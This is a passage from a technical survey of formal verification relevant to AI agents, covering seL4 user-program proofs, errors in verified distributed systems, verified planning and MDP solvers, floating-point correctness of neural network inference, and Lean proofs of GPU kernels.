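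Mansky and colleagues connected them with *interaction trees*, which list what a program may output and how it may continue after each possible input. The proof of a program starts with a tree as a kind of permission, and each system call uses up part of it. For writing a character c, the rule is:

{may write c, then do T} putchar(c) {may do T}

In a Hoare triple, if the condition on the left holds before a call, the one on the right holds when the call returns. Mansky and colleagues proved that CertiKOS's system calls satisfy such triples. As a result, when a verified program runs with these calls, its input and output form a trace allowed by the tree that specifies its behavior. If the tree for a planner permits it to output only the number of a maximal action, no proof can exist for a planner that outputs something else. The work covers reading and writing characters, but not files or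 messages between programs.

### The gap between seL4 and its user programs

User programs on seL4 do not yet have rules like these. The seL4 Microkit, a small framework for building systems on the kernel, contains a loop that waits for messages using the system call `seL4_Recv`. Paturel and others verified this loop in 2023 by assuming Hoare triples for seL4's system calls. Sison pointed out that nobody had derived these triples from the kernel's abstract specification, and said in a July 2026 talk that seL4 has not been proved correct "enough to verify its users".

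Suppose that an agent's planner calls `seL4_Recv` and waits while inference fills the array q. When inference has finished, it calls `seL4_Signal`, and the planner wakes up and reads q. The planner's proof assumes that `seL4_Recv` returns with the signal from inference and that the planner's memory is still mapped as before. For the planner this is one function call, but the kernel runs at least twice:

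1. The planner calls `seL4_Recv`. No signal is waiting, so the kernel suspends the planner and runs another program.
2. Any finite number of unrelated system calls and interrupts may follow.
3. Inference calls `seL4_Signal`, and the kernel makes the planner ready to run again.

seL4's existing theorems about the abstract specification concern one entry into the kernel at a time. To compose several, Sison's group picks out the part of the kernel's state that matters to each process: its capabilities, its memory mappings and its signals. Write a for the planner's part and b for the part that belongs to inference. The composition then has this shape:

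{P(a)} Recv blocks {R(a) ∧ P′(b)}

{R(a) ∧ P′(b)} any unrelated entry {R(a) ∧ P′(b)}

{R(a) ∧ P′(b)} Signal {Q(a) ∧ Q′(b)}

Together these give {P(a)} seL4_Recv {Q(a)}, which the planner's proof needs. The triple for unrelated entries serves as a loop invariant. It should hold because other components in a Microkit system lack the capabilities to change most of a process's state. Sison notes that if it were false for a well-formed Microkit system, the kernel would be incorrect.

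By July 2026, the group had proved that the kernel's handler for `seL4_Recv` leaves most of the caller's state unchanged and returns the expected signal if one is already waiting. The composition was still in progress, and even when complete, it will apply only to calls that return. It cannot guarantee that a signal arrives or that the planner runs afterwards, because seL4's abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose the idle thread every time.

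Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap* states that no operating system project had proved such a property for a call that waits for another user program. The blocking call in the CertiKOS work waits only for input or output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel, published after Sison's talk, may be an exception, since it covers shell commands in which one program waits for another's output. Thomas Sewell is working on a related approach for seL4. His *Splitting transitions in the seL4 Specification* proposes dividing the large steps of the abstract specification into smaller ones, and gives no completion date.

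### Sixteen errors in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data consistent across several servers even when servers crash or the network loses messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for errors in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, they read code and specifications, ran the servers on a simulated faulty network and disk, and checked whether errors found in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 errors:

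| System | Lines of code | In the specification | In verification tools | In the shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, a library for replicated servers | 34,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi, a replicated server | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar, a replicated data store | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Most errors in this layer came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's shim treated a single read from a network connection as a whole request, so a partial read crashed the server. It also erased the old copy of its data on disk before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's algorithms require a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value.

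One of the errors that Fonseca and colleagues attribute to the shim layer occurred while proved code was running. A Verdi function that lists missing log entries calls itself once per entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack space and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof had not ruled this out because its logic assumes unlimited stack space.

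IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that detects duplicate requests, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not regard it as a bug. However, a programmer who assumed that each request would take effect exactly once could build an incorrect application on a correctly verified library.

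The errors in IronFleet's tools were outside the part that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed a message that the prover had crashed. The project's download also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Together, the errors would make the build program accept any program, even one that asserted "false".

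Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the proved protocols and found none. Of 555 sampled bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocol. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Their explanation is that an error in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to break the system. The sample of verified systems is small, and the study could have missed errors in other trusted parts. But the pattern agrees with Csmith's results for CompCert and with the results for IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components and no errors in its shim layer.

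Recent errors in cryptographic software follow the same pattern. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy in dispute with developers over how the bugs are described, lists one in an unverified wrapper around code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. Another is in hpke-rs, an encryption library whose 32-bit message counter silently returns to zero when it overflows. The library then reuses a number that must be different for every message, and with one common cipher this lets an attacker forge messages. Proving the cipher's code correct doesn't ensure that its caller supplies a new number for each message.

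### An agent assembled from verified parts

Suppose an agent passes the output of a verified inference program to the verified function `best` through a few unproved lines of code. Inference produces floating-point values, but `best` takes integers, so the unproved lines drop the fraction. If the network's values for two actions are 3.2 and 3.7, `best` receives 3 and 3 and returns action 0, the worse one, even though both proofs are valid and their side conditions hold.

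Erbsen's method would expose this error. The top-level theorem would require the chosen action to have the highest value among the network's actual outputs, and proving this would require showing that the conversion preserves their order. Dropping the fraction does not preserve it, so the proof would fail there. The developers could then compare the floating-point values directly, after excluding NaN.

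Some boundary with unproved code will remain, because an agent has to receive observations and act on things outside the proof. At such a boundary, Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not treat line breaks inside a command's arguments differently, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. An agent that sends its actions as text to another program could have the same bug, with the planner choosing one permitted action and the receiving program carrying out two.

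Such boundaries are small enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues report that the interface code where they found errors was typically a few hundred lines long, and their test kit automatically detected 13 of the 16 errors. To find gaps in a specification, they also deliberately broke proved code and checked whether it still passed verification. For example, if `best` still passed after its comparison was changed to return the smallest value, its specification would be too weak.

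## Verified planning code, from 2018

The function `best` in the earlier example picks the largest of several values that another program has already computed. An agent that looks further ahead has to search through sequences of actions or compute the long-run value of each state. Since 2018, Mohammad Abdulaziz, Peter Lammich, Maximilian Schäffeler and their co-authors have verified programs for both tasks in Isabelle/HOL. Their proofs connect a mathematical definition of a valid plan or an optimal policy to executable code, usually in the functional language Standard ML.

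### A plan validator

In classical planning, the planner knows the starting state and every action has one fixed result. A state is a set of facts. Each action has a precondition and lists the facts it adds and deletes. For example, the action `move`, which takes a robot from room 1 to room 2, could require the fact "in room 1", delete it, and add "in room 2". Planners usually read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

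A plan validator decides whether a proposed plan solves a given problem. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, verified what was to their knowledge the first one. In informal notation, with I for the initial state, their specification of a valid plan π is:

valid(π) ⟺ executing π from I leads to some state M, and M satisfies the goal

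When a plan is executed, each action's precondition must hold when its turn comes, and the action then removes and adds the facts on its lists. Defining this takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL, an established C++ validator, and 163 in INVAL, a Lisp program meant to stay close to PDDL's semantics. The Isabelle definition, being shorter, is easier to inspect for mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich also tested it by proving theorems about it, for instance that a well-typed plan never produces an ill-formed state.

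A computer cannot run this specification directly, because it uses abstract sets and relations. The refinement first replaces definitions with algorithms, such as a depth-first search that decides whether one type of object is a subtype of another. It then replaces the sets with balanced search trees, a step that an existing Isabelle library automates. The final theorem is that the checker accepts if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, which rules out wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

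VAL crashed on 111 problem instances from the International Planning Competition. In one domain where VAL, INVAL and the verified checker accepted the same number of plans, the verified checker's longest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's and a fortieth as long as INVAL's. Abdulaziz and Lammich also constructed problems on which VAL accepts wrong plans. VAL treats the facts P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same, and the arguments of both spell OAOB when joined. The competition problems had not exposed this error.

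The proof covers only the checker's definition in Isabelle, which a code generator translates into Standard ML. The generator, the PDDL parser, the command-line interface and the ML compiler are all assumed to be correct. CakeML could cover the compilation step if someone also proved the translation into its language. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), by Abdulaziz and Koller, presents a similar validator for plans whose actions take time.

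### Planning with a SAT solver

A validator is no help when a planner reports that no plan exists. For that case Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified a translation from planning problems to logical formulas, which a SAT solver can then try to satisfy. The translation takes a limit h on the number of time steps. For the robot and h = 1, let x₀ and x₁ mean that it is in room 1 at times 0 and 1, let y₀ and y₁ mean the same for room 2, and let m mean that it moves. The main parts of the formula are:

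```
start:    x0 and not y0
goal:     y1 and not x1
action:   if m, then x0 and not x1 and y1
change:   if not y0 and y1, then m
```

The last line stops the solver from putting the robot in room 2 without a move. The only solution makes m true and decodes to the plan "move". With h = 0, the start and the goal would have to hold at the same time, so the formula has no solution.

The specification requires that every solution of the formula decode to a valid plan, and that the formula have a solution whenever a plan with at most h actions exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz split the translation into four steps and proved each one separately, as compiler developers do. The SAT solver itself is unverified. If it returns a solution, a verified decoder checks that the solution satisfies the formula before producing a plan. If it reports that no solution exists, a verified checker by Lammich checks the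 solver's log.

The 2020 preprint of the same title by Abdulaziz and Kurz also contains a theorem about error messages. Under this theorem, the translator rejects a problem only if the problem is ill-formed, has an action with contradictory preconditions, or has an action whose effects depend on the state. A translator that rejected every problem would violate this theorem but satisfy Leroy's definition of a verified compiler.

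For comparison, Abdulaziz and Kurz ran Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner. On at least 24 instances, Madagascar produced formulas with no solution even though a plan within the limit existed, because it wrongly excluded some combinations of actions. The verified translation was slower and often ran out of memory, since it builds the whole formula before writing any output. In the logistics domain, the solver Kissat found solutions to 358 of the verified translation's formulas and 986 of Madagascar's. When the verified translation finished, Kissat usually solved its formula faster than Madagascar's.

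This chain also stops at Standard ML. The program has about 1,200 lines and the proof about 17,500, or about 15 for each line of code. The proof begins after the Fast Downward planner's unverified translator has turned the PDDL problem into a list of concrete actions.

### Value iteration

Unlike classical planning, a Markov decision process (MDP) allows actions to have random outcomes. It consists of states, the actions available in each state s, a reward r(s, a) for each action a, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. A policy chooses an action in every state. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by λᵗ, where the discount λ is between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

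Value iteration computes the best achievable values. It starts from any guess v and repeatedly replaces it with Lv, where

(Lv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + λ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

One such update of all the states is a sweep. To see why the sweeps converge, let d(v, w) be the largest difference between two guesses v and w in any state. For a fixed action, the reward is the same under both guesses, and the expected values of the next state differ by at most d(v, w). The two bracketed sums therefore differ by at most λ · d(v, w), and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the largest difference. Hence

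d(Lv, Lw) ≤ λ · d(v, w)

A function with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, v\*, and after n sweeps the distance to v\* is at most λⁿ times the starting distance.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, proved this in Isabelle/HOL. They also proved that v\* is the highest value that any policy can reach, including policies that use randomness or remember the past. A program doesn't know v\*, so it cannot measure how far away it is. Their value iteration instead stops when

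d(v, Lv) < ε(1 − λ) / (2λ)

and a theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum. The factor 2 is there because two errors add up: the final values are within ε/2 of v\*, and the policy's true value is within ε/2 of those final values.

### A worked example

Take a discount of 0.9 and two states. In state A, "stay" pays 1 and remains in A, while "go" pays 0 and leads to B. State B pays 2 at every step forever, so its value is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Going is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for one step and going afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so "go" is best. Starting from zero, value iteration proceeds as follows:

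| Sweeps done | v(A) | v(B) | Stay: 1 + 0.9 v(A) | Go: 0.9 v(B) | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | stay |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.71 | 3.42 | go |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 4.078 | 4.878 | go |
| Limit | 18 | 20 | 17.2 | 18 | go |

The policy is right after two sweeps and stays right, because v(B) exceeds v(A) by exactly 2 from the third sweep onward, which puts "go" ahead by 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8.

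The general bound requires many more sweeps. A policy that always stays in A earns 10 there, which is 8 less than the optimum, so any ε below 8 rules it out. For ε = 7.5, two successive sweeps must differ by less than 7.5 × 0.1/1.8, or about 0.417. Sweep n + 1 changes the values by at most 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below that limit at n = 15, in the 16th sweep. For ε = 0.05, the program needs 64 sweeps. The rule must be safe for every MDP with this discount, so it cannot depend on the large gap between the two actions in this one.

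### Rounding errors

The contraction argument assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose that rounding puts each sweep's results off by at most e. Write Eₙ for the distance from v\* after n sweeps. The next sweep shrinks the old error and adds a new one:

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ λEₙ + e, and therefore Eₙ ≤ λⁿE₀ + e(1 + λ + λ² + …)

The first term vanishes as n grows, which leaves a final error of at most e/(1 − λ). At a discount of 0.9 this is 10e. When the program compares "stay" with "go", each side is off by at most 0.9 × 10e + e = 10e, so it still picks "go" if 20e is less than 0.8, which means e is less than 0.04. Double-precision numbers near 20 are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so rounding is harmless here. It matters more when the discount is close to 1 or two actions are nearly equal.

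Schäffeler and Abdulaziz avoided rounding by using exact fractions in their verified Standard ML program, but the fractions grow longer with every iteration. On 47 instances from the 2018 planning competition, with a discount factor of 0.95, exact value iteration solved 24 within four hours and 4 GB of memory. PRISM, an unverified tool that uses floating-point numbers, solved 35. A floating-point version of the verified program solved 41, but the theorem does not cover that version.

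They recovered most of this speed by having an unverified floating-point program find the values and the verified program do a final exact sweep. If the fast program returns 17.9 for A and 19.9 for B, the exact sweep gives 17.91 and 19.91, a change of 0.01. By the contraction property, the new values are within 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09 of the optimum, no matter how the fast program found the old ones. In its best configuration, this combination solved 40 instances.

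### Reaching a goal with a given probability

Many safety questions involve no discounting. One example is the probability that a system ever reaches a target state, where λ = 1 and the contraction argument fails. If a state leads to the target with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to itself, the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1. But an estimate that starts at 0 rises only to 0.001 in the first sweep, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.01 reports 0.001.

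Interval iteration keeps a lower bound that starts at 0 and an upper bound that starts at 1, and stops when the two are close. In the example it needs 4,603 sweeps to bring them within 0.01. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, verified this algorithm with ordinary floating-point numbers. Their code rounds every operation on the lower bound down and every operation on the upper bound up. Rounding can then widen the interval but never push the true probability out of it. The top-level theorem guarantees that, for every state s,

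lower(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ upper(s)

where P(s) is the lowest probability of reaching the target under any policy. (A matching theorem covers the highest.) The proof that the two bounds meet holds for real numbers only, so a floating-point run could in principle end with a wide interval. On 49 benchmark instances, with 1 million to 100 million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and the verified code was about as fast as two unverified versions.

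This chain reaches LLVM code, which is lower-level than Standard ML, and an unverified compiler then translates the LLVM code into machine code. Kohlen and colleagues put the verified code into an existing tool, mcsta, whose parser and preprocessing they trust. They also trust a small piece of code that converts each probability from a fraction with a 64-bit numerator and denominator into two floating-point bounds. This code converts both integers to floating point and then divides, rounding once up and once down. Double-precision numbers represent all integers exactly only up to 2⁵³, so converting larger ones may also involve rounding. If that rounding goes in the wrong direction, the bounds may not enclose the true probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

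### Models too large for a table

All these solvers store a number for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a state. A network of 19 computers, each working or broken, has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) verifies an algorithm that represents the value of a state as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one that is 1 when a particular computer works and 0 when it does not. If the weights converge, the paper's theorem bounds the distance from v\* by 2λ/(1 − λ) times the change that one more exact sweep would make, which is 18 times that change when the discount λ is 0.9. The bound holds even when the functions are badly chosen, but it is then large.

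The algorithm finds the weights by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. An unverified solver computes the answer, and a verified checker tests it using a *dual solution*, which specifies how to combine the constraints to bound the sum. Suppose the task is to maximise x + y where x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. The solver returns x = 2 and y = 1, with a sum of 3. Adding the constraints and dividing by 3 gives x + y ≤ 3, so no larger sum is possible.

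The checker handled a linear program with about 80,000 constraints for the network of 19 computers. The solver found no exact solution for larger networks. The development has about 20,000 lines, two thirds of them for generating code, and the verification goes only as far as the code in the programming language Scala. The proof also revealed that constraints generated for different parts of a policy could accidentally share variables, a problem not discussed in the algorithm's original publication.

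### Proving the planner or checking its plans

Verified planning programs often leave the search to unverified software. Whether a small checker is enough depends on the guarantee one wants:

| Guarantee | What the checker needs besides the answer |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid | Nothing |
| No plan has h or fewer actions | The SAT solver's log for the limit h |
| A plan with k actions is the shortest | The log for the limit k − 1 |
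| No plan exists at all | A description of a set of states that contains the start but no goal state, and that no action leaves |
| A policy is within ε of the best | A value for every state |

If the robot's only door is locked, the set containing just the state "in room 1" proves that no plan exists. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed a system of certificates for proving that a planning problem has no solution. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* describes a checker for these certificates, verified in Lean 4. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers problems in which actions take time.

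With a checker, developers can change the planner without redoing any proof. The planner could even be a neural network, since the validator's theorem holds for any list of actions. But a checker cannot ensure that the planner finds a plan when one exists. A plan validator would not have caught Madagascar's error, because Madagascar had produced no plan to validate.

Certificates can also be too large to use. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that short certificates for all such problems exist only if NP = PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking a certificate may therefore take as long as the search itself, in which case proving the planner correct becomes more attractive. Kohlen and colleagues note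 another difficulty for interval iteration. One more sweep could confirm that the bounds enclose a fixed point, but without a discount there may be several, so the checker would also need evidence that the enclosed one is the true probability.

### The model the planner was given

Every theorem in this section concerns the problem file or MDP that the program takes as input. A validated plan to walk through a door fails if the door is locked and the file omits the lock.

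In the two-state example, suppose that the true reward in B is 1 per step, but the model sets it at 2. The true value of going is then 9 and that of staying is 10, so the verified planner recommends the worse action, even though its theorem still holds. An error of at most δ in the rewards has the same effect as a rounding error of δ in each sweep, and shifts the optimal values by at most δ/(1 − λ). The planner's proof puts no limit on δ, although the floating-point standard limits e.

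A learning agent has to estimate the rewards and probabilities from experience, and its estimates are least reliable for states it has rarely visited. If it has never been to B and assumes B gives no reward, a verified planner will correctly compute that staying is optimal in the estimated model. The agent then never goes to B, never corrects the estimate, and gets 10 when 18 was possible. Ruling this out requires a theorem about how the agent explores and learns, such as a bound on its regret.

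## Neural network inference and training code, from 2017

The planners in the previous section take values and rewards as given. In a learning agent, a neural network often supplies them. The inference code may not compute the function that the network's weights define, or the function itself may be bad even if the code computes it correctly.

In the two-state example, a tiny network could have one weight per action, 17.2 for "stay" and 18 for "go", and multiply each by an input of 1. Correct inference code would output 17.2 and 18, and `best` would pick "go". If training had instead produced 18 for "stay" and 17.2 for "go", the same correct code would output those values, and `best` would pick "stay", the worse action.

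Write f_W for the function that the weights W define. Leaving rounding aside, correct inference means:

code(W, x) = f_W(x) for all weights W and all inputs x

A compiler-style proof chain can establish this, because it treats W as data. But a statement that holds for every W, including weights that an attacker chose, does not separate good networks from bad ones. Good behaviour is a property of one particular W. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of such a property:

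x ∈ D_in ⟹ f_W(x) ∈ D_out

Here D_in is a set of inputs and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs for them. Someone has to define both sets, but nobody has a formula for, say, the set of all images that show a pedestrian.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

f_W is a function over the real numbers, but processors compute it with floating-point numbers. The IEEE 754 standard defines the result of each basic operation as the exact result rounded to a number that the format can represent, so a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications has one correct answer. Flocq, a Rocq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, formalises these formats and rounding rules. CompCert uses Flocq as its model of floating-point arithmetic, so its theorem covers the rounded results.

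A different sequence may have a different one. Take the three numbers 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in the 32-bit format, float32, whose representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart:

(100,000,000 + −100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 + −100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, −99,999,999 is not representable, so it rounds to −100,000,000. If the total is the value of action 1, and action 0 has value 0.5, then `best` picks action 1 with the first order of addition and action 0 with the second.

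Most of the work in a network consists of dot products, sums of the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one for its multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. Each rounding changes a number by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Apart from a tiny extra term for results very close to zero, this gives:

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

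The argument holds for any order of additions. For the three numbers above, the bound is about 36, so 0, 1 and −30 are all within it. With 3,072 inputs, γₙ is about 0.0002 in float32 but about 3.5 in the 16-bit format, where u is 2⁻¹¹. The 16-bit error bound is therefore larger than the sum of the products' sizes.

A specification of inference therefore has to fix an order of addition or allow an interval of results. Fixing the order restricts how the hardware can share the work. Adding 1,024 products into one running total takes 1,023 additions, each of which must wait for the one before. A graphics processor (GPU) can finish in 10 rounds by adding pairs at the same time, but that is a different order. If the specification named the pairwise order instead, it would rule out programs that divide the sum differently to suit another chip or matrix size, and programs whose threads add to a shared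 total in whatever order they finish.

An interval lets the hardware return any value within it, but every later part of the agent must work with all of those values. `best` is safe only if the highest value exceeds the next highest by more than twice the error bound, much as with rounding in value iteration. Worst-case bounds also grow quickly from layer to layer. The online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves a bound for a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. It allows rounding to change an output by up to 5,100, while the largest change measured was 0.000016.

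The same book shows that ordinary compilers do use different orders. It reports training each network through two independent compilers from identical weights. After one training step on a simple network, the two losses (the measure of error that training reduces) agreed to within about 0.0000002. For a network that computes variances over about 100,000 numbers, they agreed only to within about 0.0001, because the compilers had summed those numbers differently.

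### Optimisations and library functions

Compilers also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. In float32, let a = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). With separate instructions, a·a + c is 0, and with the fused instruction it is 2⁻²⁴. The fused result is more accurate, but a compiler can't make this change if its correctness theorem requires the compiled program to produce exactly the same results as the source program.

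Heiko Becker and colleagues addressed this for CakeML in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (2022). They gave the source language a looser semantics that permits such optimisations, and used a separate analysis to bound the distance from the real-number result, with HOL4 checking the analysis's results. The top-level theorem relates the machine code to the program's meaning over the real numbers. Work on LLVM, the compiler framework behind many machine learning tools, is at an earlier stage. Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025), in *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, present a preliminary Rocq proof of the fused instruction for a single expression, a*b+c.

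Functions such as the exponential, which many networks use, are harder to specify. IEEE 754 recommends correct rounding for them but does not require it. The exact value can lie so close to the midpoint between two representable numbers that there is no way to tell in advance how many digits a program must compute. A proof can leave the exponential unspecified, assume an error bound for it, or verify an implementation. *Dandelion* (2022) describes a checker for polynomial approximations of such functions. The checker's exact fractions grew so large that one multiplication inside HOL4 could take 6 hours, so its developers used CakeML to produce a verified binary for the slow part.

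Even a function built from basic operations can lose a mathematical property when it is computed in floating point. Mathematically, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But Manino and colleagues give two float32 inputs for which the computed result decreases, from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at about 15.000003. If a network applied SoftSign to two such scores, `best` would pick the one with the lower original score.

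### From network definitions to C code

A proof about inference code also needs a formal definition of the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides one in the proof assistant Lean, with an interface modelled on PyTorch, the most common neural network library. It represents a model as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication. Each operation is defined once for any kind of number, so the same graph can be interpreted over the reals, float32 or intervals. An array's dimensions are part of its type, which catches the common mistake of adding a list of numbers along the wrong axis of a table and getting a plausible but wrong result.

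TorchLean includes a bit-level model of float32 arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that its core operations return the exact result rounded to float32, as long as no result overflows or becomes NaN. Running a network in this model is slow. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. To run at realistic speeds, TorchLean calls ordinary GPU code. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code matches the definitions, including in memory layout, rounding mode and order of addition.

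Automatic verifiers for C already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, but they cannot yet reliably prove the missing link. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right verdict for each program from its construction or from exhaustive testing. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying them with C code for the mathematical functions barely helped. For now, proving inference code correct requires people or AI agents to construct the proof in a proof assistant.

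### Proofs about GPU kernels

The code that runs a large network consists mostly of *kernels*, which here means small programs that thousands of GPU threads execute together. On NVIDIA hardware, programmers usually write them in CUDA, a dialect of C++. A compiler translates CUDA into PTX, a documented assembly-like language, and a second compiler, `ptxas`, translates PTX into SASS, the instructions that the chip executes. NVIDIA publishes neither the source code of `ptxas` nor a full description of SASS. A check like seL4's, which compares the compiled code with its source, would need a formal model of SASS.

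Two projects from late 2026 verify kernels above that level. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had AI models write CUDA kernels for 30 PyTorch programs and prove in Lean that each kernel gives the same float32 results as its program. The specification uses TorchLean's definitions and includes the order of addition. It leaves the exponential function undefined, but the program and the kernel must call it with the same argument. The proof therefore holds for any implementation of the exponential, as long as PyTorch and the kernel use the same one.

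The system proved all 30 kernels equivalent to their specifications with Claude Opus 5, and 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The proofs cover a sequential version of each kernel, produced by a small unproved translator. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the threads do not interfere with each other and stay within their memory. It accepted 23 kernels from each model. In total, 22 kernels by Opus 5 and 11 by GPT-5.6 Terra passed both checks.

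The failed attempts show why the number format matters. One kernel by Opus 5 computed max(0, y) by testing whether y < 0. Floating-point numbers include a negative zero, which is not less than zero, so the kernel returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0. A proof over the real numbers would not have revealed this error. GPT-5.6 Terra's kernels for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, found the largest score with a library function that ignores NaN, whereas the specification passes NaN on. This difference is serious for an agent because a later check cannot catch a NaN that earlier code has dropped.

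Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) made the opposite choice in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*. They model the threads and the GPU's memory in detail but treat every number as an exact real. Suppose that thread 0 writes 1 to a cell that held 0, both threads wait at a barrier, and thread 1 then reads the cell. The model first lets the read return any value, then discards every execution that breaks NVIDIA's published memory rules. A read must return either the initial value or one that some write stored, and the barrier places the write before the read, so the read can only return 1. Without the barrier, it could also return 0, and a proof that relies on reading 1 would fail. Where NVIDIA's documents are ambiguous, the model allows more executions, so that any mistake in interpreting them makes correct kernels unprovable rather than incorrect ones provable.

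| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift each element | 18 | 1,077 |
| Matrix product, one thread per result | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix product in tiles, for Ampere chips | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix product with overlapping copies, for Hopper chips | 98 | 16,973 |
| Attention (FlashAttention) | 67 | 2,045 |
| Mixture of two expert layers, three kernels | 120 | 5,722 |
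| Threads that take jobs from a shared counter | 15 | 876 |

Attention is the operation with which language models combine information from different positions in a text. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ, it computes the average of the values, weighting each vⱼ by e^(sⱼ). Large scores would overflow, so programs first subtract the highest score. FlashAttention does this in one pass, before it knows which score will be highest. It keeps the highest score so far, m, and two sums that satisfy a loop invariant, like the one for `best`:

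A = Σ e^(sⱼ − m) and B = Σ e^(sⱼ − m) · vⱼ, over all j seen so far

When a higher score m′ arrives, the program multiplies both sums by e^(m − m′), and the invariant holds again with m′ in place of m. At the end, B/A is the answer. Rescaling relies on the rule eᵃ · eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, which does not always hold in floating-point arithmetic, as Browne and colleagues point out. In float32, then, the proof could show only that FlashAttention and ordinary attention differ by a bounded amount, not that they are equal.

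Koska and colleagues also proved, for each kernel and every permitted launch, that at least one complete execution exists. This guards against an error like the one in CakeML's theorem, whose conditions no machine state could meet. They did not prove that a kernel always finishes, so it might hang, though a timeout can detect that. They also assumed that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined. This is difficult to prove because `ptxas` may move a later store ahead of a faulty instruction, so examining the run up to the first fault is not enough. The kernels are hand-written and simpler than compiler output, and the model covers one GPU whose memory no other program changes.

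Combining the two projects would be a natural way to get a theorem that covers both parallel threads and floating-point rounding. Both use Lean, but they have no intermediate level in common, because one describes sequential float32 programs and the other describes parallel programs over the reals. Someone would have to add floating-point numbers to the PTX model, then either prove the translation from CUDA to PTX correct or check its output. Even then, `ptxas`, the driver and the chip would remain in the trusted computing base.

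### Certified robustness

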